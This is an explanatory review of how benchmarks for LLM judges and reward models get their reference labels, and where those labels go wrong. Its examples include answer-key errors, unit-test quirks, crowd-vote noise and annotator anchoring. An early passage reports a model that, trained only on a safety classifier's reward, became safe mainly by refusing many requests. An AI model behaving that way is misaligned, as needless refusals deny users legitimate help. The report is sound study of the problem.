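# Reliability of reference labels in benchmarks for LLM judges

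## What a reference label is and what a judge benchmark does with it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades, classifies or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use such judges for grading that no simple program can do, such as deciding whether a travel article is any good. To find out how far they can trust a judge, researchers run it on a judge benchmark, a fixed set of items, each with a verdict that somebody has already decided is correct. That verdict is the item's reference label. In the simplest case, the judge's score is the share of items on which its verdict matches the label. Many researchers call reference labels "gold labels" or "ground truth", but they are only the verdicts that the benchmark treats as correct, and they can be wrong.

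### What judges do

LLM judges were first used to compare models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 graded chatbots' answers to open-ended questions, either by choosing the better of two answers or by scoring a single answer. Judges can also pick the best of a model's attempts at a problem to show to the user.

Judges also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a number for each, and gradually shifts towards answers that earn high numbers. Nobody can compute that number directly for open-ended tasks, so developers have a judge score each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, as *EvoRS* (2026) describes. This costs little. In one experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps. Many developers instead use a reward model, which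 returns only a number, not a written verdict. Benchmarks for reward models work the same way as benchmarks for other judges, so the term "judge benchmark" covers both.

A third use is safety filtering. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* classify user messages, replies or whole conversations against a policy that the developer has written. Safety classifiers can also be used in training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which a safety classifier's verdicts were the only reward. The trained model became almost perfectly safe, largely by refusing a great many requests. A second reward that also penalised needless refusals avoided the problem. The classifier's verdicts may well have been accurate, but they covered only one of the things the developers cared about. The case still shows how much a judge can affect training, and why it matters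 whether the judge has been tested properly.

### One item, from question to score

In an invented item, the question is "A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" Answer A is "16:25", with no working. Answer B shows its working in three tidy steps but contains an error in carrying the minutes over the hour, so it gives 16:15. The benchmark's author works out that the correct time is 16:25 and records A as the reference label. A researcher then shows the judge the question and both answers, without the label, and asks which answer is better. The judge's choice counts as correct if it matches the label.

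Judges often pick an answer by its position, so in practice the researcher asks twice, with the answers in opposite orders. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 24%. Researchers differ on how to score contradictory verdicts. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counts the item as wrong. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) averages over the two orders, which is more forgiving, so two published scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

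Suppose the benchmark has 350 such items and the judge's choice matches the label on 280 of them, so its score is 80%. Nobody checks the train timetable again during scoring. If the author had made the same mistake as answer B and recorded B as the label, the benchmark would have marked a judge wrong for correctly picking A and given credit to a judge that picked B for its tidy layout.

### Item formats

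The train question is a pairwise choice, and a judge that guesses gets 50%. With a reward model, the researcher has it score the two answers separately and counts a win if the answer with the reference label gets the higher number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, give the usual reading of those numbers, the Bradley–Terry model. If the answers score r(A) and r(B), the probability that people prefer A is

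exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance of being preferred. Benchmark accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not by how much.

In a best-of-four item, the judge has to find the one right answer among four. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this format because guessing then earns only 25%, which leaves more room between a guess and a good score. The format also makes the label harder to get right, because the item is valid only if all three rejected answers are worse than the chosen one. For questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", the benchmark has a separate format called Ties. There the judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right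 and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones.

On safety items, the judge usually labels a single reply to a question "safe" or "unsafe" instead of comparing replies. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark of this kind with 37,660 replies. About 81% of the replies with a settled label are safe, so a judge that always answered "safe" would score about 81% accuracy without catching any unsafe replies. The paper therefore reports how many unsafe replies each judge catches and how many safe ones it wrongly flags.

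The last common format is a numerical rating. People and the judge rate the helpfulness of the same answers, and the researcher computes the correlation between their ratings, which is 1 if both rank the answers in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On 300 answers from HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings, Subramanian found correlations of 0.43 to 0.44 for general-purpose models and up to 0.50 for models built only to make decisions. These correlations are well below 1, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from the judge and how much from inconsistent human raters.

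### Three things a label can mean

The label on the train item records that an answer is objectively correct. Such a label is wrong if the author's answer key is wrong, if the question has a second valid answer that the author missed, or if a checking program misreads a right answer because of its formatting. Tan and colleagues rank correctness second among three criteria: an answer should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then have a pleasing style. If a model is asked for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" therefore ranks above the true statement "1+1=2", because "Barcelona" at least attempts the question.

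Safety labels usually record whether a reply follows a stated policy. C-SafeQA labels the reply, not the question, so a refusal is safe however alarming the request was. A faithful translation of prohibited text is unsafe, even though translating looks like a mechanical task. A policy label is wrong when the labeller misapplies the policy, for instance by marking a clean refusal "unsafe" because the question was shocking. The label may still be right if someone finds the policy too strict, and two benchmarks with different policies can both be right when they give the same reply opposite labels. Checking such a label requires access to the policy, and Yang and colleagues have kept their detailed internal policy private.

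A preference label records what people chose. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a case from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. A user had asked whether 1 + 1 makes 11. One reply treated the question as a joke, the other explained the difference between adding numbers and writing them side by side, and the recorded vote went to the explanation. That label would be wrong if the user misclicked or voted carelessly. If the benchmark is supposed to represent users in general, the label would also be wrong if few others shared the voter's taste. A factual error in the preferred answer would not make the label wrong, because the label doesn't record whether the answer is true.

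Problems arise when researchers treat a preference as a judgment of quality. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) show a pair of answers from an earlier dataset in which they could see no difference in quality. The pair was labeled anyway, perhaps because one annotator liked longer answers. Tan and colleagues make a similar point about hard questions, where crowd workers short of time may pick the longer or more plausible-sounding answer.

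### Mistaken labels and items with no right answer

Changing the train item's label from B to A fixes the item, but some items have no correct label. Cao and colleagues give the example of two home-workout plans on which 19 LLM judges split 8 to 11. All 19 judged the second plan more specific, and the 18 that answered consistently about insight all judged the first more insightful. The judges agreed on these qualities but weighed them differently. Either label would be defensible, but neither would make the item a fair test of a judge's accuracy.

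Cao and colleagues warn against treating a split vote as a matter of taste, since outside evidence can settle many disagreements. Their results support this. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 86% of comparisons of individual qualities such as clarity or level of detail, but they agreed only 66% of the time on whether the final answer was correct. So a fair share of disagreements probably involves a judge that has a fact wrong, and telling these from differences of taste requires checking the item itself.

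The two problems also need different repairs. A researcher can correct a mistaken label, but has to rewrite an item with no right answer, remove it, or score it differently. Zeng and colleagues rewrote or discarded pairs with no right answer. Yang and colleagues kept a third label, "disputed", for replies that nobody could give a single stable label, either because the reply was ambiguous or because the policy did not cover it. They left those 465 replies out of the judges' scores.

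### From crowd votes to checkable answers

The main benchmarks have moved from labels that record which answer people prefer towards labels that record which answer is correct. For MT-Bench, in 2023, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and found that GPT-4 agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Later that year Zeng and colleagues released LLMBar, which has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not but often looks more polished. Their expert annotators agreed on 94% of items, compared with 63% for MT-Bench, or 81% excluding ties. In 2024 Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from many existing sources, including LLMBar and MT-Bench, partly because annotators' disagreements had limited accuracy on older preference sets to 60 to 70%. JudgeBench, also from 2024, has 350 pairs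 on hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Its labels come from checkable answers, and GPT-4o did barely better than guessing on it.

Judges have since improved. In Subramanian's tests of November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% on JudgeBench, missing about 19 of 350 pairs. With so few errors left, even a handful of wrong labels matters. On MT-Bench, however, every judge Subramanian tested, weak or strong, scored between 80% and 86%, close to the rate at which the human voters had agreed with each other. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the remaining error is in the votes.

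### Slow people, cheap models

Better labels mostly require more human work, which Zheng and colleagues called "exceptionally slow and costly". Some researchers have models write the labels instead, even though they know the objections. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against relying on model verdicts, but its own code-quality benchmark has human scores for only 15 of 54 code directories. A model scored the other 39, after being tuned until it came within 0.3 of the human scores on average. The stated reason was that the alternative was "having no benchmark at all".

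The objection to model labels is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 items, each also labelled by 100 people. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had erred independently. By Kohli's estimate, the nine votes held about as much information as two independent ones. Even when all nine models gave the same label, it matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. Many of the items were hard for people to agree on, so these figures may be worse than they would be on clearer material.

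Models are also poor at finding errors in existing labels. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested a panel of models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence each. The panel flagged 1.7% of the pairs, while 5.5% were bad by human judges' standard. Even if every flag had been right, the panel would have missed more than two thirds of the bad pairs.

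Having a person check a model's labels helps, but it does not make the labels fully independent of the model. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 proposed labels for whether an AI agent had kept to a policy, and one human reviewer checked each label. In a later blind review of 100 cases, the reviewer's verdicts differed from the labels on two. But *AgentPolicyForge* had discarded the cases that failed the first check instead of relabelling them, and some of those may have been cases that a model like Sonnet 5 gets wrong.

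## Labels taken from checkable answers or built into the test

When a question has a known answer, benchmark developers can label replies without asking anyone which they prefer. They can look up the answer, run a test, or plant an error in one reply so that they know in advance which is worse. The judge benchmarks JudgeBench, RewardBench 2 and *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) rely heavily on such labels. These labels are inexpensive to produce and, on hard questions, probably more accurate than votes. But they come from fixed rules, and a rule can mislabel an item without anyone noticing.

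### Turning exam questions into pairs

JudgeBench starts from existing test sets that have an answer key or a checking program. Its knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The reasoning and mathematics questions come from LiveBench, and the coding problems come from LiveCodeBench, which collects them from programming contests.

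Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times. For the knowledge set, they drew 100 questions from each of 14 subjects and had it answer each one five times, for 7,000 answers in total. A program compared each final answer with the key. For code, it ran unit tests, which check whether a piece of code gives the expected output. Only questions with both correct and incorrect answers could supply a pair. Of the 1,400 knowledge questions, 347 qualified, and the researchers picked 11 per subject at random.

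The program that compared answers could mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. It looked for the chosen letter five times in a row, and in one case GPT-4o's reasoning reached the correct option, I, but its final answer was "IIIIi", which the program counted as wrong. A pair built on that answer would have contained two correct answers, one of them labeled incorrect. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues gave a second model, GPT-4o-mini, the question, the key and the answer, and asked whether the answer was correct regardless of format. They threw out every answer that the program and the second model graded differently, which was about 2% of GPT-4o's answers to the knowledge questions. Of the 350 pairs in the finished benchmark, 154 are on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

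### Why the authors avoided crowd votes

Tan and colleagues doubt that crowd workers can judge correctness on hard questions, though they trust the workers to tell whether an answer follows an instruction or reads well. With an answer key, nobody has to understand an answer's reasoning to label it correct or incorrect.

An item from RM-Bench shows the advantage of checkable answers. The task is to write a Python function that rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves going away from zero. One reply uses Python's built-in rounding function, with a confident explanation that it rounds this way, but the built-in function rounds 14.5 to 14. A unit test catches the error, while a hurried reader might well believe the explanation.

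However, an answer key only shows whether the final answer is correct. GPT-4o was instructed to take its best guess if it could not work out the answer, and a lucky guess counts as correct. A model that guessed at random among ten options would get at least one of five answers right about 41% of the time. The label on a pair with a lucky guess would still point to the right letter, but the reasoning in both answers could be equally bad, which would give a judge little basis for choosing between them.

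### Why one model writes both answers

Tan and colleagues took the correct and incorrect answers from the same model. They rejected the simpler option of using a different model for each because a weaker model's mistakes may be too easy to spot, and because a judge could go by differences in style instead of checking the content. Judges also tend to favor text from their own model. With GPT-4o writing both answers, the correct ones average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the incorrect ones 561, so length doesn't help a judge tell them apart.

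The drawback is that the pairs are unusually hard for GPT-4o, because they come from questions it answered inconsistently. To measure this effect, the researchers built another 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude was 64.3% accurate on the GPT-4o pairs but only 44.8% accurate on its own. Surprisingly, GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), which Tan and colleagues take to mean that Claude's pairs are harder in general. A model's score on pairs it wrote is therefore not comparable with other models' scores, although the size of the disadvantage is hard to estimate.

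### RewardBench 2, domain by domain

Malik and colleagues wanted questions that were not already in the tests developers use to evaluate their models, so they took about 70% of the questions in RewardBench 2 from people's real conversations with chatbots. These questions have no answer key, so the team needed other ways to decide which of four replies was best.

| Domain | Items | What decides the label | Human check of the replies |
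|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement between two models | None described |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program that tests a stated constraint | None described |
| Mathematics | 183 | The most common answer among several models | Every item |
| Safety | 450 | A model applying written rubrics | Half or all, depending on the account |
| Focus | 495 | Rejected replies answer an altered question | The method only |
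| Ties | 102 | The authors' own lists of right and wrong answers | Every item |

**Factuality.** Some replies are ordinary model output, and others come from models that Malik and colleagues instructed to make subtle factual errors. They give two accounts of how they labelled the replies. In the main text, two models independently judge whether each reply is accurate, and a reply gets a label only if they agree. In the appendix, GPT-4o alone sorts the replies, the team puts four of them into an item, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picks the most accurate. The team discards the item if Claude's pick differs from the chosen reply, which removed around 30% of items. The appendix procedure checks less about each reply, but it does check whether the chosen reply is the best of the four, which is what the score depends on. In both accounts the labels depend on models' judgments, and GPT-4o wrote some of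 the replies it sorted.

For the items on precise instructions, Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each user's question, such as "Answer without the letter u", and made sure it suited the question. A short program then checked whether each reply met the constraint. Each item has one reply that does and three that do not. All four come from the same model, because otherwise a judge might have to choose between a poor reply that obeys the constraint and an excellent one that breaks it, and Malik and colleagues say it is not clear which should win. They also dropped the constraints that damaged the replies most, such as making each word start with the next letter of the alphabet.

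For each mathematics question, several models strong in the subject answered five times each, and the most common answer became the reference answer. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged which replies matched it. Its judgments were unreliable because correct replies can differ in rounding or units, so the team checked every item by hand.

**Safety.** GPT-4o judged replies against rubrics adapted from CoCoNot, an earlier dataset about when a model should decline a request. Each item has one reply that properly declines, in full or in part, and three that comply. The team left out several kinds of requests where people disagree about what a model should do.

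It is less clear how many safety items a person checked. In the first version of the RewardBench 2 paper, the table lists only a model judge and rubrics for this domain, and the main text mentions no manual check, but the appendix says half the items were checked by hand. The appendix of a later version says all of them were. The team may have checked the rest between versions. However, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) still puts the share at roughly half, and Land also co-wrote RewardBench 2, so half is the safer assumption.

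In the Focus domain, a model slightly rewrites the user's question. The chosen reply answers the original question, and the three rejected replies answer the rewritten one. This works only if the rewrite changes the question enough. If a user asks for a short poem about autumn and the rewritten version asks for a short poem about October, a reply to the second may also suit the first. The team checked that the method worked but did not check each item, even though Focus is the largest domain.

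**Ties.** The authors wrote these questions themselves, with some help from AI models, and checked them by hand.

People checked the replies in about 27% of RewardBench 2's items if they covered half of the safety domain, or 39% if they covered all of it.

### Planting errors in good answers

RM-Bench takes built-in labels further. Liu and colleagues objected to benchmarks that pair a strong model's reply with a weak model's, because a judge can pick the winner by recognizing the stronger model's style. For their general chat questions, they had GPT-4o write a reply and then insert an error into it. The prompt for inserting errors included 23 worked examples, which was enough to get GPT-4o to produce false statements. In one item, the correct reply says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the corrupted one says entanglement. Human annotators checked that the original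 was correct and that the corrupted reply contained the error, and the researchers dropped any question that failed either check.

*RM-Bench* reports 183 chat questions in its text but 129 in its table. The smaller number is probably right because it brings the benchmark's total to 1,327 questions, which fits the 1.33 thousand reported in *AdaJudge* (2026), a later paper that uses RM-Bench.

For code and mathematics, the researchers sampled several replies from GPT-4o and used unit tests or an answer key to find a right one and a wrong one, much as in JudgeBench. For safety questions that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the chosen reply helps and the rejected one comes from GPT-4o instructed to be overcautious. For truly harmful questions, the chosen reply refuses and the rejected one comes from a model without safety training.

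Each reply then appears in three styles. GPT-4o's original replies are usually long, with headings and bullet points. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a plain version, then summarize that to make a concise one. Pairing each version of the right reply with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. A comparison is "hard" if the right reply has the plainer style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average at the time, got only 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

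All nine comparisons share one label. Liu and colleagues describe how they checked the original replies, but they do not describe a separate check that a summary still contains the planted error or still answers the question.

### Right answers marked wrong

Land and Bikel examined suspect items in these benchmarks and found several in which the "wrong" reply was as good as the "right" one. In a JudgeBench question about two points on a circle, both replies reach the correct letter and neither repeats it exactly five times, yet the benchmark labels one correct and the other incorrect. So the second model's check reduced the formatting problem but did not remove it.

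Unit tests can mislabel replies in a similar way. One RM-Bench item asks for a function in the programming language Go that keeps only the words starting with a given prefix. The two replies use essentially the same loop, yet one is labeled "incorrect". When no words match, one function returns an empty list and the other returns Go's "nil" value, which is probably why the labels differ. Most programs treat the two alike, but a strict test can count them as different.

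A filtering mistake can affect more items in RM-Bench, because each question produces nine comparisons. One question is "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" The chosen reply should have given advice about the game, but both replies refuse on the grounds that they cannot encourage violence. The chosen one does then offer to help with checkers. The filter meant to remove refusals from the chosen replies missed this one, which added nine bad items to the benchmark.

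Summarizing can also remove what made one reply better. In one example, a user asks for an implementation of Timsort, a sorting method, in the language Lean 4. Both shortened replies are one-sentence descriptions with no code, so neither does what the user asked. They differ only in whether they call the last step "merge sort-like" or "divide-and-conquer", which is not a good reason to prefer one.

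### Mistakes copied from the source

A benchmark that reuses an existing answer key also includes its errors. Land and Bikel found that later benchmarks had copied errors unchanged from several sources, including MMLU-Pro.

JudgeBench's second check cannot detect wrong answer keys. Suppose the key for a question gives C when the correct option is D, and GPT-4o answers D four times and C once. The program marks the D answers wrong and the C answer right. GPT-4o-mini gives the same verdicts because the researchers showed it the key and asked only whether each answer matched. The resulting pair penalizes a judge for picking the correct answer. If GPT-4o had answered D all five times, JudgeBench would have dropped the question because no answer matched the key. Dropping such questions removes some wrong keys by accident, but those that GPT-4o sometimes matches remain.

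Sometimes the question itself is faulty. A coding item in the first RewardBench asks for a function that returns the second-smallest number in a list, or "None" if there isn't one. But the required format lets the function return only a whole number. Both replies return a placeholder number instead, and Land and Bikel conclude that the item has no proper answer.

### Replies that obey the rule but help less

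A reply can also pass its test and still be worse than one that fails. Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn and wants an answer without the letter u. "Run cool water over it for twenty minutes" is good advice but breaks the constraint twice. "Leave it alone" passes, so a program would label it the better reply. Tan and colleagues rank following the instruction ahead of being correct, which makes that label defensible under their ranking. Land and Bikel treat such cases as labeling failures when the rejected reply better serves the user's purpose. Malik and colleagues took all four replies from one model, which makes such mismatches less likely, but a model can still write a worse reply when it has to avoid a common letter.

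RM-Bench's hard comparisons raise the same problem on a larger scale. They may pair a correct one-sentence reply with a detailed explanation that contains one planted error. Liu and colleagues argue that the correct reply should win regardless of style, and they interpret the low scores as evidence that reward models give too much weight to presentation. Land and Bikel argue that the short reply's lack of detail can outweigh the error. Either view can be right, depending on the item. Mistaking superposition for entanglement ruins a one-line definition, but a small error in a long, useful travel guide may matter less to the reader than having almost no guide.

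Liu and colleagues have some evidence that their labels measure something useful. They took four reward models and a language model trained with each, and compared the reward models' RM-Bench scores with the language models' results on mathematics, coding and safety tests. The correlation was 0.55, against 0.21 for the first RewardBench. With so few models, though, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Even a solid correlation would show only that the labels are useful on average, since a benchmark can predict training results fairly well and still contain many bad items.

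## Labels assigned by human annotators

Benchmark developers need human annotators for items that have no answer key, such as photo captions or judgments about whether an email reveals too much about someone. They also need annotators to check the reasoning behind an answer, since a lucky guess can match the key, as in JudgeBench. The reliability of the labels depends on whom the developers hire, how many people label each item, what instructions the annotators get, and what they can see when they decide.

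### Three questions about each pair

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a benchmark for judges that process images as well as text. It has 5,211 pairs of responses. Answer keys and other existing labels determine the preferred response in a little over half of them, and human annotators labelled the remaining 2,421.

Some of these pairs answer general requests, such as writing a fairy tale based on a painting or describing a photo in detail. Three annotators each answered three questions about every such pair:

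- Is response 1 correct?
- Is response 2 correct?
- Which response is better, or are they about equal?

Annotators decide by majority vote whether each response counts as correct. If only one does, it gets the label. Otherwise, the label goes to the response that most annotators preferred. The researchers drop a pair if the three annotators give three different answers to the comparison, or if most of them call it a tie.

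Suppose two captions describe a street scene. All three annotators accept caption A, and two of them notice that caption B mistakes a tram for a bus. Caption A wins because it is correct, even if an annotator liked B's style better. If both captions had been accurate, two votes for A and one for a tie would have made A the preferred response. The benchmark puts these two kinds of pair in separate categories, so readers can tell whether a judge is making factual errors or disagreeing with the annotators' preferences.

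For exam questions and mathematics problems, which do have answer keys, the researchers had experts read responses whose final answers matched the key and decide whether the reasoning was also sound. The experts found flaws in so many that the researchers removed 40% of the items. The responses came from models of late 2024 answering questions about images, so the share would probably be lower today, but it still shows how often flawed reasoning can lead to an answer that matches the key. Reading the reasoning also gives some protection against a wrong key, since an argument for a wrong answer must contain an error, which a careful expert should notice.

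### Pilot rounds and instructions

In pilot rounds, Yasunaga and colleagues found that annotators had different ideas of what counted as an error. Some flagged details that were unclear from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. It was also unclear how to judge a caption like "this is a photo of a person", which contains nothing false but is useless as a detailed description. The researchers therefore told annotators to look only for major errors and major omissions. All three annotators then agreed about a response's correctness in 75% of cases, up from 61%. For comparisons, the share without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

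A rough calculation shows what this gain is worth. Suppose each annotator is right with probability p, and they err independently. All three then agree with probability

p³ + (1 − p)³.

If annotators make errors independently, the 61% agreement under the old instructions implies that each is right about 85% of the time, and the majority of three would be wrong on about 6% of responses. Under the new instructions, 75% agreement implies that each is right about 91% of the time, and the majority would be wrong on about 2%. Annotators tend to mislabel the same difficult items, so the true error rates are probably higher.

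Part of the gain also comes from asking an easier question, since annotators who may ignore small errors have less to disagree about. "Correct" now means "free of major errors and omissions", which is a sensible standard for a judge benchmark, but a judge loses points under it for rightly objecting to a small error.

Yasunaga and colleagues publish their final instructions in full. The list of major errors mistakenly defines a reasoning error as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer", which describes good reasoning. The experts probably understood the intended meaning. Outsiders can catch such mistakes only when developers publish their instructions.

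Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) also used pilots to adjust the working conditions in *PrivacyAlign*. They asked crowd workers whether messages written by AI agents leaked private information or left out something the recipient needed. After three pilots with five people each, they simplified the instructions, gave each person fewer items, and added a warning for contradictory answers. They also required written explanations of a minimum length. A language model flagged vague explanations, and the researchers reviewed the work of annotators with many flags and removed all labels from those whose work was poor.

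### Experts, crowd workers and the number of votes

Yasunaga and colleagues paid $250 an hour for experts found through the data-labelling company Surge AI, while Tamber and colleagues paid crowd workers £10 an hour. The exam questions cover 30 college subjects, and few crowd workers could judge whether an argument about the acidity of three compounds is sound. For privacy, 599 annotators from more than 20 countries are arguably a better source than three specialists, because ordinary people's expectations help define what counts as a leak.

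Developers can spend less on expertise by having experts check only a sample of the labels, as Yang and colleagues did for C-SafeQA, or by using junior researchers, as Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did for *VerifyBench*. *VerifyBench* tests whether a judge can tell that a response matches a reference answer. Its four annotators had five months to a year of experience in LLM reasoning research and received an hour of video training before they started. At least two of them labelled each item, and one of two doctoral students settled any disagreement.

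When only one annotator labels each item, there is no second label that could reveal a mistake. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one author checked 132 verdicts by a panel of models on whether a review had spotted an error planted in a paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had given credit and the author had not, which suggests that the panel was a little generous. But the author may have been too strict, and no second annotator checked the verdicts.

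Researchers with only one annotator can partly compensate. For *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier items, renamed and shuffled, without seeing the original labels. This measures consistency, but a consistent annotator can still be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) uses control images with known answers to measure the annotator's error rate and correct the results for it. The correction is imprecise because the annotator reached a clear verdict on only 14 wrong labels among the controls.

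Developers who use more than one annotator have to choose between a vote and adjudication. For a yes-or-no label, having two people label every item and a third decide only the conflicts gives the same result as a vote among all three, because the third vote matters only when the first two differ. Adjudication therefore gives better labels than a vote only if the adjudicator is more skilled or has more information. In VerifyBench, the adjudicators had more research experience, worked in subjects they knew, and could see both annotators' answers. Adjudication is also cheaper than a three-person vote, because two annotators who are each right 91% of the time, and err independently, disagree on only about 16% of items. Neither method catches a mistake that the first two annotators share.

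Both methods also depend on people labelling independently. If annotators discuss an item first, one confident person can persuade the others, and three votes may provide little more evidence than one. Asking the same person again later is not a reliable safeguard, at least for preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their stated preferences. Its suggestions include having annotators state their criteria before they choose.

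### Checking a model's label

Many developers have a model propose labels and ask people to correct them. This seems quicker than labelling from scratch, but it can lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An annotator may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen on their own.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing an LLM's suggestions affects human labels in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, people read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and marked which of 20 themes came up, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested themes when working unaided. When people could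 see the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, whether or not people were told that the suggestions came from an AI.

This made GPT-4 look much better. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed ones, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels people had chosen with its help. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, gained about as much from its own suggestions. People took longer with GPT-4's help, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds unaided, although some of the extra time probably went on a question about how useful the suggestions were.

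Labels that GPT-4 helped to choose cannot serve as an independent test of GPT-4, but the experiment does not show that they were worse than unaided labels. Unaided annotators may forget some of the 20 themes. They applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts on their own and to 19 when GPT-4 made suggestions, and there is no independent answer to show which figure is more accurate.

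In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels matched the model's 43.9% of the time when the experts worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. This gives little support to Schroeder and colleagues' later suggestion that experts might be less influenced by a model than crowd workers are.

Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators corrected many wrong suggestions. VerifyBench's annotators saw verdicts from Llama 3.3 70B already filled in. If these had swayed them much, that model should have scored unusually well on the finished benchmark, but it scored 83%, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, scored 92%. The annotators evidently overruled the model quite often, though the comparison is imperfect because Yan and colleagues picked the final items to balance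 correct and incorrect responses. The annotators had a reference answer to check against, whereas Schroeder's crowd workers had only their own reading of a conversation. Anchoring is probably weakest when annotators can check the suggestion against something firm. For the harder version of VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues hid the model's verdicts.

### Showing the model's view afterwards

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that fully manual benchmarks also tend to contain many labelling errors. A common compromise is to have people commit to a label before they see the model's output. In *RITE* (2026), three people labelled each of 100 agent runs, and the researchers locked those labels before revealing the automatic ones. Tamber and colleagues show annotators only a neutral summary of what each message contains, with no judgement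 on whether anything is a leak, and then let them revise their labels. The model's output can be useful at this stage. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), human annotators missed the label "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", but a model correctly applied it.

People often miss a model's mistakes even when they have formed their own view first. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 experts rate 12 teaching videos and then look at an LLM judge's scores. The researchers had replaced some of these with scores that were wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts to verify the scores and not copy them, but did not mention the planted errors. The experts disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with sound scores 10% of the time, and seldom changed their own ratings in either case. Rating first therefore seems to limit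 anchoring, but a single reviewer checking a judge's output this way would miss more than half of its serious errors.

Adjudicators can also be influenced. In the same study, one researcher settled the final scores after reading the experts' ratings, their discussion and the judge's comments. The judge's scores differed from the final ones by 0.55 points on average. The same system running on a GPT model, whose comments the adjudicator had not used, differed by 1.00. The two systems differed from the experts' blind ratings by almost the same amount, 0.85 and 0.87 respectively. Some of the judge's advantage may be deserved, because it had pointed out real mistakes in the videos. But a benchmark whose adjudicator reads one judge's comments may favour that judge over its rivals.

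### Reviewing only what the judges flagged

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, to check LLM judges' criticisms of AI agents. The judges had read transcripts of agents serving customers or analysing data, and flagged each step that seemed to contain an error, with a reason. The data scientists first discussed practice transcripts to agree on how to use a set of categories, then sorted the flags into them. Each transcript took them 20 to 30 minutes.

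| Judge | Right step, sound reason | Right step, poor reason | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 250 | 112 | 68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 157 | 109 | 187 |
| Qwen3-235B | 148 | 68 | 32 |
| All | 555 | 289 | 287 |

About a quarter of the 1,131 flags were false alarms. The annotators reviewed only transcripts with at least one flag and labelled only the flagged steps, so an error that every judge missed has no label. Pisupati and colleagues chose this design to save work, and they acknowledge that it cannot measure how many errors the judges miss.

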